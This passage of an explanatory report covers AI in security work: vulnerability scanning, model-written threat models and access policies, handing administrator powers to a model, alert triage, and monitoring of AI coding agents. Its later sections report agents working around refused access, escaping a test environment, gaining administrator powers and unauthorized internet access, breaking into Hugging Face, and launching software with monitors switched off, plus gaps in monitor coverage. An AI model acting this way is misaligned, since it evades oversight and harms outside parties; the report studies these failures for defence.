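The last report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so the scanner's precision was 91% for bugs, compared with 11% for vulnerabilities. This helps explain how Anthropic can report such a high true positive rate while maintainers complain about the findings. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings low severity, and curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability.

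Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but much too long, and he says they too often label bugs as vulnerabilities. He writes that many recent AI-written reports describe problems that require strange combinations of options nobody is likely to use. The proposed patches were occasionally almost right, but most fixes needed human work. He says invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and the harder problem now is the very large number of accurate ones.

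On 26 October, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people could help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws. He is also considering leaving OSS Scanner if its findings remain this trivial.

### Sending fewer reports

GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for flaws in other people's software, does more of the checking itself. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Peter Stöckli of GitHub explains that a researcher checks by hand that each bug exists and is worth a maintainer's time before the team reports it. The team generally drops less severe findings. Every report includes a demonstration of the flaw and its impact, and usually comes from a researcher's own account. The team also answers questions, works on the fix with the maintainers and helps test it. Stöckli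 believes these practices together contribute to the lab's 95% fix rate.

That is far above Glasswing's 12.4%, but Stöckli doesn't say how many reports there were or how long maintainers had to fix the flaws, and many of Glasswing's reports are recent. Cornelißen says that KIberschutz, a small AI-assisted search that his organisation runs, checked and reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Both figures come from the teams concerned, but they suggest that maintainers fix most flaws when they receive a manageable number of well-supported reports. The fix rate also depends on which flaws a team reports. The less severe flaws that GitHub's researchers drop may stay in the code without lowering the lab's fix rate.

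## Designing permissions, threat models and other defences

Besides fixing the flaws it finds, a company can limit the harm that an undiscovered flaw or a dishonest employee could do by deciding in advance who can access which parts of a system. Security engineers have known how to do this for decades, but the work is slow and dull, and companies often skip it. Language models could do much of this work.

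### Threat modelling

A threat model describes what a system contains, how outsiders can reach it, and what an attacker might try at each point. Engineers usually write one from diagrams and their own knowledge of the system. A language model can draft one from the code, or from a written description if the code doesn't exist yet.

Stöckli told Help Net Security that before GitHub Security Lab's agents look for flaws in a web application, they list its components, its entry points and the actions users can take. For most of these, they also record what the software is meant to do, because the same behaviour can be a feature or a flaw. For example, running commands is a vulnerability in a library that does it as an unintended side effect, but not in one designed to do it. Attackers can exploit the vulnerability only if untrusted data can reach that code.

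For the web shop with the invoice flaw, part of a threat model might look like this:

| Entry point | Intended behaviour | What an attacker might try |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice download | Customers download their own invoices | Change the number in the address to get someone else's |
| Photo upload | Staff add pictures of products | Upload a program disguised as a picture |
| Password reset | The owner of the email address chooses a new password | Guess the code in the reset link |
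| Refund page | Accounts staff refund up to the price paid | Open the page as a customer, or refund more than the price |

The middle column is probably the most valuable, because it lists the rules that the shop's code must follow. In Anthropic's test on logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5 did far better when it was also given the rule that the code broke. A threat model could supply such rules, but a language model that infers them from faulty code may mistake the fault for intended behaviour. If none of the shop's pages checked who owned an invoice, the model might treat invoices as public. Someone who knows the business should therefore read this column. Stöckli says his team rarely discards the agents' results but sometimes adds information from other sources.

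Source code also contains little information about how people run a program, which helps explain why Mythos Preview overstated the severity of many flaws. A threat model drafted from code alone could be wrong in the same way, for example by ranking the refund page as the shop's greatest danger when people can reach it only from the accounts office.

Practitioners disagree about how closely to direct the model. Stöckli says older models needed more instructions for the same task, but too many can make newer ones perform worse by limiting their creativity. His team tests prompts against each other and drops any instruction that doesn't help. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, gives its agents much more structure. According to PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches security testing, Mandiant's agents follow the stages of a human review, including a threat model, and receive written rules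 drawn from consultants' experience. PentesterLab doubts that this is the best use of agents that can read more code and try stranger ideas than a person can.

Cloudflare's harness also begins by describing the software's structure. It grew out of about 450 lines of instructions. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the company has kept the attack scenarios and lists of flaw types from those instructions nearly unchanged and considers the prompts the most valuable part of the system.

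Stöckli gives no figures, and the measurements from code review conflict. Detailed procedures more than doubled the number of flaws that SuperIntel's agents found, while revising the instructions made no measurable difference at Airbnb. Instructions may help when they contain knowledge the model lacks and hurt when they prescribe a worse order of work than the model would have chosen. A company can test whether its own instructions help by running its threat-modelling prompt with and without each block of them on a system whose past flaws it knows, and counting how many of those flaws each threat model covers.

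### Writing narrow permissions

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. A program that makes backups, for example, needs to read the files it copies but not anyone's email. An attacker who takes over the program can do only what the program was allowed to do.

SELinux, a security system for Linux, can enforce this in great detail. An administrator labels programs and files and writes rules for which kinds of program may do what to which kinds of file. SELinux blocks everything else. In his post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris argues that few people outside the military use it because it is so annoying to configure, and that companies tend to choose AppArmor, which is easier but generally considered less secure. He says nobody wants to write a hundred lines of permissions for one script and then work out which permission is missing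 each time it fails. He expects language models to do this work very quickly.

Shlegeris understates how common SELinux is, since Android and Red Hat's version of Linux both come with it switched on. But the suppliers write those policies, and few companies write detailed ones for their own scripts, so his point about labour holds. SELinux also has a companion program, `audit2allow`, that turns logged refusals into rules automatically. It doesn't judge whether the program should have attempted the refused action. A language model could make that judgement, in a loop like this:

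1. A person writes down what the program is for and what it must never be able to do.
2. The harness runs the program with no permissions, on a test machine with invented data.
3. The model reads the first refusal in the log and decides whether the program's purpose requires that action. If it doesn't, the model stops and reports the attempt to a person.
4. If it does, the model proposes the narrowest rule that serves the purpose.
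5. A policy analyser, an ordinary program that works out what a set of rules permits, compares the new policy with the list of forbidden actions. If there is a conflict, the harness sends the error to the model, which tries again.
6. The harness reruns the program with the new policy and returns to step 3, until the program finishes without a refusal.
7. The harness attempts several forbidden actions to confirm that the system refuses them, and a person approves the policy.

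Suppose the web shop has a script, `shop-backup`, that copies invoices from one directory to a backup store. The loop might go as follows:

| Run | Action refused | Permission the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files in `/srv/shop/invoices` | List that directory |
| 2 | Read `/srv/shop/invoices/0001.pdf` | Read any file in that directory |
| 3 | Connect to the backup store | Connect to that store and nowhere else |
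| 4 | Create `invoices/monday.zip` in the store | Create new files in the store's `invoices` folder |
| 5 | None | None |

In a simplified notation, the finished policy is:

```text
allow shop-backup to list     /srv/shop/invoices/
allow shop-backup to read     /srv/shop/invoices/*
allow shop-backup to connect  backup-store
allow shop-backup to create   backup-store/invoices/*
```

The second and fourth rules took some judgement. The second covers more than `0001.pdf` because a rule for that file alone would have made the script fail on the next invoice. The fourth lets the script create files but not change or delete them, so an attacker who takes over the script can't destroy earlier backups.

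The model could have finished sooner with a policy like this:

```text
allow shop-backup to list, read              /srv/*
allow shop-backup to connect                 backup-store
allow shop-backup to create, change, delete  backup-store/*
```

The script works just as well with these rules. But an attacker who controls it can now erase every backup, and can read salaries if the company keeps them in `/srv/payroll`. A loop that stops as soon as the script works would accept either policy, and would probably move towards the broad one because broad rules cause fewer refusals. The analyser prevents this if the list from step 1 includes "must not read anything outside the invoice directory" and "must not change or delete backups". It can prove that the broad policy's first rule permits reading `/srv/payroll` without waiting for the script to try.

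The analyser doesn't check whether the list of forbidden actions is complete. If the model writes that list too, it may omit payroll in both places. The loop also finds only the permissions that the program uses during the test. If `shop-backup` makes a special archive every January, the policy will block it, and an administrator in a hurry may respond by allowing everything. Tests should therefore include rare tasks and failures, such as a full disk. The report in step 3 is important because a loop that grants whatever the program requests will also authorise an attack, for example if someone has tampered with the script so that it tries to read the password file.

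### How often model-written policies are wrong

There is much less evidence on model-written permissions than on code review. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who work at Apple, tested a related task in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026). They had a model translate sentences such as "nurses may read prescriptions" into Rego, a language for access rules that software can enforce.

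They compared two ways of using Claude. In the simple method, Claude received the sentence and a short request for Rego code. In the longer method, it first split the sentence into separate policies and extracted the decision (allow or deny), the person, the action, the resource, any condition and the purpose. Ordinary software checked these against a list of the organisation's terms. Claude then wrote the code, and a compiler and a linter (a program that checks code for common mistakes and bad style) looked for errors. If they found any, Claude received the messages and tried again, up to three times. Other checks looked for two conditions that models often drop, and generated tests tried requests that the policy should allow or refuse. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, satisfied the linter and passed both kinds of test.

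| | Simple request | Longer method |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences translated, of 372 | 77 (20.7%) | 206 (55.4%) |
| Correct policies, as a share of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct policies among the 77 sentences that both translated | 74.0% | 90.9% |

Most of the rise from 15.3% to 50.3% that the paper emphasises comes from translating more sentences. There was still a useful improvement on the 77 sentences that both methods translated, where the share of faulty policies fell from 26% to 9%. The longer method produced nothing for 166 sentences, although the dataset's labels identified a person, an action and a resource in every one. A missing policy is less dangerous than a policy that runs but permits too much, because an administrator can easily notice that it is missing.

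Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe several errors of that kind. A model may drop a condition such as "for their team". It may turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. It may leave out the default refusal, so that some systems let through a request that no rule covers. In the web shop's policy for invoices, a dropped condition could look like this:

```rego
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "customer"
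    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "invoice"
    # Missing: input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

This rule compiles and passes a test that customers can open their own invoices. But it also lets every customer open everyone else's invoices, which is the flaw the shop already had in its code. Only a test in which one customer tries to open another's invoice exposes it.

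For the errors that matter most, the samples were tiny:

| Requirement in the sentence | Simple request | Longer method |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit rule that denies access | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| A condition on who owns the resource | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A condition on status, such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look because the longer method checked for exactly these ownership and status conditions and sent the policy back if one was missing. The scores show that a simple hand-built check can correct a known weakness, but not how well the method handles conditions nobody wrote a check for. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say they have not yet covered conditions such as "during business hours".

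The missing deny rules may also be less serious than the paper suggests. If software refuses everything by default and no rule lets nurses change prescriptions, nurses can't change them even without a rule against it. The missing rule matters when another policy gives nurses broader access, or when the software blocks only what a rule explicitly denies. Both happen in large organisations, where many teams add rules to the same system.

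A policy that this study counts as correct may still not match the meaning of the sentence, because the tests came from the same extracted parts as the policy. If Claude misread the sentence at the start, both could share the mistake. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this and suggest having a separate model or a person write the tests. The study also measured translation from clear sentences, so it doesn't show how well a model would choose permissions for a program like `shop-backup` from a log of refusals.

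### Protections that other settings switch off

Even a well-written policy can fail if another setting cancels it. In October 2026, Anthropic published the results of using Claude to look for such conflicts and other unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, Chris Rohlf (2026) argues that repairing flaws one by one scales poorly, because developers who fix a flaw, even a critical one, learn nothing about those that remain. Restricting attackers' access to code makes all the unknown flaws in it harder to exploit at once.

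The projects contained more than five million lines of code. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 affected security. If the security options were spread evenly, each project would have about 154, which can form nearly 12,000 pairs. No team tests that many combinations by hand, which may explain how one conflict between options lasted 21 years. In the affected program, one option required users to prove their identity with a certificate, and another was supposed to delay the check. When both were on, the server skipped the check and accepted connections from anyone.

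Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes how Claude looked for three kinds of problem: code that outsiders can reach by default for no good reason, settings that weaken each other, and complex code that runs before a security check. Claude reported 493 issues, including 162 combinations of security settings that the software accepted without an error, a warning or any documentation of their joint effect. Of these combinations, 94 disabled a protection.

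In four unrelated projects, the problem involved rules that block computers by name. Suppose an administrator blocks `bad.example`. When a computer connects, the server receives only a numerical address, such as `203.0.113.7`, and has to look up the name. If another setting turns lookups off, the server compares `bad.example` with `203.0.113.7`, finds no match, and lets the computer in. Each setting is valid by itself, so checking them one at a time finds nothing wrong. Someone could write a check for this pair, but would first have to know that the two settings interact.

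All 11 projects that were meant to restrict functions to logged-in users contained code that outsiders could reach without logging in. Anthropic said these findings weren't immediately exploitable on their own, so the 493 issues don't belong in a count of security holes, unlike the vulnerabilities in the previous sections.

Claude checked its findings by running the software and recording which code ran. Where outsiders could reach code by default without good reason, it added a gate, a check that keeps the code from running unless it is needed. It then compared the changed program with the original, using the project's own tests and another set that examined the program's behaviour from outside, and the results had to be identical. If a gate would change the program's behaviour under other settings, Claude left it for a person to review. Help Net Security doesn't report how many findings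 were wrong or how many problems Claude missed.

Tests of this kind can show that a gate doesn't break anything they cover, but they can't show that it blocks every route. OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, contained about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code. Outsiders could reach this code even when an administrator had excluded the algorithm, because the program processed a user's key before checking whether that type was allowed. After Anthropic reported this, OpenSSH 10.5 moved the check earlier. Claude then found that a user could still get around the check by misstating the type of key or by sending a certificate, which took a different path through the code. Further changes in OpenSSH 10.6 closed both routes and reduced the amount of code that outsiders can reach in a standard installation by about a fifth.

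Anthropic had made a similar mistake in Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) reports that the tool read some settings from a project folder before the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder. In one case, a malicious project could use this to run a command at startup. Anthropic fixed the problem by waiting to read those settings until the user had decided whether to trust the folder.

The same approach can narrow permissions in a running system. Anthropic says Claude can compare a system's logs with its configuration and point out unused features, such as an old protocol or a forgotten dashboard, so the operator can switch them off. This reverses the permission loop by starting with everything allowed and removing whatever doesn't appear in the logs. It has the same weakness with rare tasks, because a feature that staff need once a year will look unused for most of the year.

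### Giving the administrator's powers to a model

Some employees need dangerous permissions for ordinary work. A system administrator who can delete old backups to free up space can also delete the new ones. Shlegeris proposes "trust displacement", in which the company takes the power to run administrative commands away from its staff and gives it to a language model. Staff then tell the model in plain English what they need.

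He sees this as safer than having a model watch the commands that people type, because a skilled insider can write a command that looks harmless. On Linux, this command deletes backups that are more than a year old:

```bash
find /backups -mtime +365 -delete
```

If the administrator types a minus sign instead of the plus sign, the command deletes all the backups from the past year and keeps the old ones. A monitor reading thousands of commands could easily miss the difference. Under trust displacement, the model writes the command, and the administrator can only make a request, such as to delete the old backups. An insider who wants to destroy the recent backups, or a thief who has stolen an administrator's password, has to ask for that openly or invent a reason.

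However, the model now has the combined powers of everyone it replaced. A spy who corrupted one administrator used to get only that person's permissions, whereas a trick that works on the model may give any employee access to everything. Whoever can change the model's instructions has the same power. If the model stops working, nobody can repair the system unless the company has kept emergency accounts.

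A trick can be worded like an ordinary request. An employee might write, "We finished moving to the new backup store yesterday, so please empty the old one." Emptying it would be disastrous if the move hadn't happened, so the model has to check the new store first. The employee may not know that the request is harmful. InfoQ describes a controlled exercise in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction, and concludes that approvals and classifiers are limited in how well they can judge intent.

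The company also cannot safely let the model decide by itself who is entitled to what. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether language models follow rules about which roles may see which data in a database. It found that they persistently granted some requests they should have refused and refused some they should have granted. Ordinary software should therefore check the employee's entitlement before the model sees the request.

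Shlegeris accepts that people may be able to trick the model, but argues that an insider would have trouble practising, because the company can dismiss a spy after one detected attempt, even if the hundredth attempt would have worked. He also notes that a spy could prepare by studying publicly available models at home. His argument works best for attacks that take many steps. If the model detects 90% of attempts at a single-step attack, such as erasing the backups, one insider in ten still succeeds on the first try, and the company learns who did it only after the backups are gone.

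Asking a person to approve each of a model's actions is a weak defence. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. It has put most of its effort into limiting what an agent can do, reasoning that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases. One such limit lets Claude Code change files only in its working folder and blocks network access by default. According to InfoQ, this reduced permission requests by 84%.

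Anthropic's software development is partway towards trust displacement. In its account of how it secures this work, Anthropic says that an internal version of Claude merges more than half of the company's code, while engineers decide what to build and keep final approval. Full trust displacement would also remove the engineers' ability to merge code themselves.

A company that adopts the idea can reduce the new risk by applying least privilege to the model as well. It can run separate instances for backups, user accounts and networks, each behind an access policy that the model can't change, instead of giving one model every permission. It can require two people to approve a few irreversible actions. It can also set the backup store to block all deletions for 90 days, so that even a request that fools the model can't destroy the latest copies.

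## Monitoring running systems and AI agents

People and programs can misuse even the narrow access they need for their work, so somebody has to monitor how they use it. Security staff have long done this with software that raises alerts. Language models can now do part of this work, and companies that run AI agents have begun using them to monitor the agents too.

### What a monitor sees and when it judges

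A monitor can receive the commands people type, the logs programs write, or records of network connections. A monitor for an AI agent usually receives the agent's trajectory and sometimes also its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

A single event is often ambiguous. The command `find /backups -mtime -365 -delete`, which erases the past year's backups, would be disastrous on a web shop's backup server but harmless on a test machine that holds only invented data. A monitor that receives only the command can't distinguish these cases. It usually can if it also receives the machine's name and the administrator's current task, but this extra context takes longer to read and may contain private information.

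The timing of the check determines what the monitor can still prevent:

| When the monitor judges | What it can do | What the timing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Block the action or ask a person | Everyone waits for the check, and a false alarm stops legitimate work |
| Just after the action | Stop the session or lock the account | Some damage may already have happened |
| Later, in batches | Start an investigation and compare many sessions | An attacker may have had hours or days |

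The 2025 paper *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* puts the delay of existing language model systems at three to five seconds per alert and calls this far too slow for live use. A few seconds hardly matter for an alert that would otherwise wait an hour for a person, but they matter much more when a model checks every action before an AI agent takes it. An agent that makes 200 tool calls would spend over 13 minutes waiting if each check took four seconds.

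Developers can avoid most of that delay by checking only the risky actions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model reads any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. If the call is risky, the second model blocks it or asks the user to confirm it.

Checking just after each action delays nobody and works well against slow attacks. Copying a large database may take hours, so an alert after ten minutes can keep most of the data from being copied. Deleting the backups takes seconds, so the same alert would come too late. Reviewing sessions in batches is slower still, but it can reveal patterns that no single session contains. For example, an employee who copies 50 invoices every night might not look suspicious on any one night.

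### From an alert to a decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks for break-ins. It collects logs from many machines in a searchable system called a SIEM (security information and event management), and detection rules raise alerts when events match a pattern. Most alerts are harmless. In tier-1 triage, the first stage of review, an analyst either closes each alert or escalates it to a specialist. A closed alert may get no further review, so if an analyst mistakenly closes an alert about a real attack, the attack can continue undetected.

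Suppose the web shop's SIEM raises an alert because a user account in the accounting department downloaded 4,000 invoices at two in the morning. The analyst, or a model that can search the SIEM, first finds out whose account it is, which device it used and what else it did that night. The analyst or model then lists possible explanations and looks for records that would support or contradict each one.

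| Explanation | What the records should show | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled export | The same download in earlier months | No earlier downloads of this size |
| An employee working late | The employee's usual laptop and location | A new device in another country |
| A stolen password | A login from a new device, perhaps after failed attempts | A new device, after 14 failed logins |

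A stolen password is the best explanation, so the model escalates the alert, and a specialist can lock the account. If the same office computer had made the same download at the end of every month, the model could reasonably have closed the alert.

In his post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris argues that this work is limited by the time people have to find out why something happened and understand the relevant code. He expects capable models to relieve that shortage, so a company could investigate every automatic alert properly. He also notes that the investigating model doesn't always need to read text that the suspected person or program chose. The times, account records and network addresses might be enough to investigate the downloaded invoices, and an intruder would then have fewer chances to plant misleading instructions.

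In Shlegeris's other monitoring proposal, a model checks every command an administrator types, along with its context, before the command runs. If the command looks very suspicious, the model blocks it and alerts someone else at the company. If it looks only somewhat suspicious, the model lets it run and marks it for later review, without telling the administrator. Shlegeris compares this with multi-party authorisation, in which a second person has to approve an action. Companies can't afford to have a colleague approve everything, but a model could check every command.

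The threshold for blocking would have to be high. If a company's administrators type 10,000 commands a day and the model wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it interrupts them about 100 times a day and sends someone else as many alerts. Staff would soon ask for the monitor to be turned off. But a high threshold lets more of the subtle attacks through to the later review, and by then a routine-looking command like the `find` one above has already erased the backups.

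### How well models triage alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested models on the whole task, including the search for evidence. They replayed four days of recorded activity from an enterprise network, including an attack, through a working SIEM. Each system tested received one alert at a time and had to decide what to look up before closing or escalating it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack.

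The team first tried five common ways of organising a language model agent. They ranged from a single pass with a few searches to several independent investigations followed by a majority vote. All five missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But the agent may have searched the wrong hour or machine. If the web shop's model looked for logins in the wrong time zone, it would find nothing unusual about the account that downloaded the invoices.

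Asking an agent to review its own conclusion made its decisions less accurate overall. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another, the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, which corrected 25 decisions but made 132 right ones wrong. In these reviews, the agent mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of gathering more. Agents in four of the designs retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again.

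Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to correct these faults. One agent decides what evidence the case needs, and another runs the searches. The first agent then commits to a proposed decision. A third agent, working independently of the first agent's reasoning, looks for evidence against the proposal and for missing information. A fourth agent makes the final decision. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one, and it can ask for another round of searches.

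The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | Best of the five designs | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts escalated, of 225 | 134 | 218 |
| Attack alerts missed | 40.4% | 3.1% |
| Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 | about 1 | about 12 |

AIDA caught 84 more attack alerts and raised about 11 more false alarms. If only one alert in a thousand came from an attack, about 8% of its escalations would be correct at the same rates, but an analyst would still have far fewer alerts to read. AIDA worked nearly as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download.

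The results may not carry over to other networks. The team designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts, which gave AIDA an advantage over the five earlier designs. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the rest. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known this in advance, and the filter would be a poor choice elsewhere because a failed request on most websites is usually a broken link.

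This makes the failures of the five ordinary designs more worrying, because the agents closed many attacks that were not well hidden. It also means AIDA's high recall applies almost entirely to scanning, in which an attacker looks for weak points. Only two alerts in the sample came from the attacker gaining higher privileges, which is usually much more serious.

Studies in working security operations centers (SOCs) have mostly measured how people use the models. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes about 14 months of fieldwork at a large university, where two doctoral students worked as SOC analysts and built an assistant for the job. For a typical alert, the assistant checks whether an outside address is known to be malicious, finds the internal machine that contacted it, identifies the machine's owner, and drafts a report. Its tools can only read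 data, so a bad investigation can waste time but can't alter anything. The model runs on hardware inside the SOC, so private data stays there.

Other analysts could use the assistant during the last four months, and they reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it cut the time its heaviest users spent on a ticket by 30 to 50%. They think analysts adopted it mainly because they could check its evidence easily. For example, the assistant included a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the analysts had suggested.

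The time saving is uncertain because it relies on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. The heaviest users may also be the people the assistant helped most. The reuse rate doesn't measure accuracy, since an analyst who trusted the assistant too much would copy its mistakes too. Banstola and colleagues mention an earlier study, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained factual errors.

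*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, covers a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The analysts mainly used it to understand evidence and did not hand over high-stakes decisions. Their most common request was to explain commands (31% of queries). The survey also covers a randomised trial of Security Copilot, in which Microsoft reported gains in speed and accuracy. The trial was unblinded and Microsoft was testing its own product, so it is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be.

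### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

Monitoring AI agents is similar to triage, but the monitor can often read much more about what the agent was trying to do. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some internal systems and read the code of the safeguards around them, so the company wants to know if they do anything unintended.

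*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model it had released that month, to monitor the agents. The monitor received the full conversation, the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigned a category and a severity and alerted staff to suspicious cases. Staff saw only the sessions that looked problematic, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

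OpenAI's monitoring system covered more than 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups. Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden plan.

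A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read every one. Even if all of them were false, the false positive rate at that level would be at most about one in 10,000. This is an achievement, because false alarms accumulate quickly over millions of sessions. But a monitor could also raise few alerts because it misses most misbehaviour, so recall matters too.

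On recall, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own, along with others that they had not reported. This shows that the monitor added something to human vigilance. It doesn't establish the monitor's recall, because employees tend to report the cases that are easiest to notice, and a monitor will probably notice those too. Suppose there were 200 real cases:

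| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Cases that employees reported | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Cases that the monitor flagged | 50 | 15 | 65 |

This monitor would have caught all the reported cases and found 45 others, but its recall would be only 32.5%. The share of reported cases it caught would be a fair estimate of recall only if employees were as likely to report a subtle case as an obvious one. With only ten reports, a perfect score would also be compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%, even for the kinds of case employees notice.

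OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways. Planting known cases still measures recall better than counting employee reports, because the testers know how many cases there are to find, but the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour they thought to plant.

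The monitor was useful even though its recall was unknown. In one case, an agent that had been refused access kept trying to get around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI investigated and found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became less common but didn't disappear. However, a review after the session can't stop the agent in time. OpenAI said that faster reviews would make the system more valuable and might eventually let it check actions before they ran.

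### Missing coverage in the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking their cybersecurity test in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI said in its August technical report on the incident that it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring more on internal coding than on research workloads such as training and tests. The 99.9% coverage it reported in March therefore didn't apply to these agents.

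The research environment did have conventional security tools, and they raised several alerts:

| Date | What OpenAI's tools detected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Trouble in an internal software service | Staff found that agents had gained administrator powers, and OpenAI rebuilt the service |
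| 19 July | Unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day it found signs of a link to Hugging Face |

The tests had resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The first alert came two weeks before the break-in, and staff had correctly identified the test that caused it. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Better detection alone might not have changed the outcome, because people had already dismissed or failed to pass on some of the warnings.

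OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests of its most capable models, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It also added sensors on individual machines and automatic tests of its alarms. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also building software to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

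Under this rule, staff need a good reason to let the activity continue, whereas in June they let it continue by default. AIDA applies the same principle by requiring more evidence to close an alert. The rule makes false alarms more disruptive, since each one may interrupt an important training run. That seems acceptable for severe alerts if they are rare.

By September, OpenAI had announced monitoring of full trajectories for internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, in the *Safety overview* (2026) published with Astra's release. It also added monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost".

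OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a monitoring system in which each layer passes suspicious cases to the next. The first layer is a set of probes on the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to the remaining cases. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that the reviewing model reads the reasoning and tool use, while the investigating agent can read the whole transcript to work out how a series of actions fits together.

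OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through this system. It would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

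The September case is better evidence than the replay of the July incident, because OpenAI had studied that incident closely before it ran the replay. A replay also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alert, or how many false alerts they would have received that week. In both cases, the monitor reacted after the agents had left their permitted environment. Thirty minutes was early enough in the replay only because the agents took more than a day to break into Hugging Face.

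Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that chain-of-thought monitoring gives little practical protection, because a monitor that can detect a problem in a single trajectory may not raise useful alerts across millions. The distinction is important, but his conclusion seems too strong. OpenAI's coding monitor had already reduced tens of millions of trajectories to few enough alerts for people to read, and the September alert reached a person quickly. Recall and coverage remain the weaker points.

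Coverage was still incomplete in October. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that the system could monitor only 75 to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. The March figure covered only coding agents, so coverage had not necessarily fallen since then. OpenAI also reported several cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A company therefore has to count unmonitored agents as well as alerts from monitored ones.

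### Relying on written reasoning

An agent's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, and it can explain an otherwise ambiguous action. For example, if an agent deletes a test file, the log shows only the deletion, but the reasoning may show whether the agent was tidying up or removing a test its code had failed.

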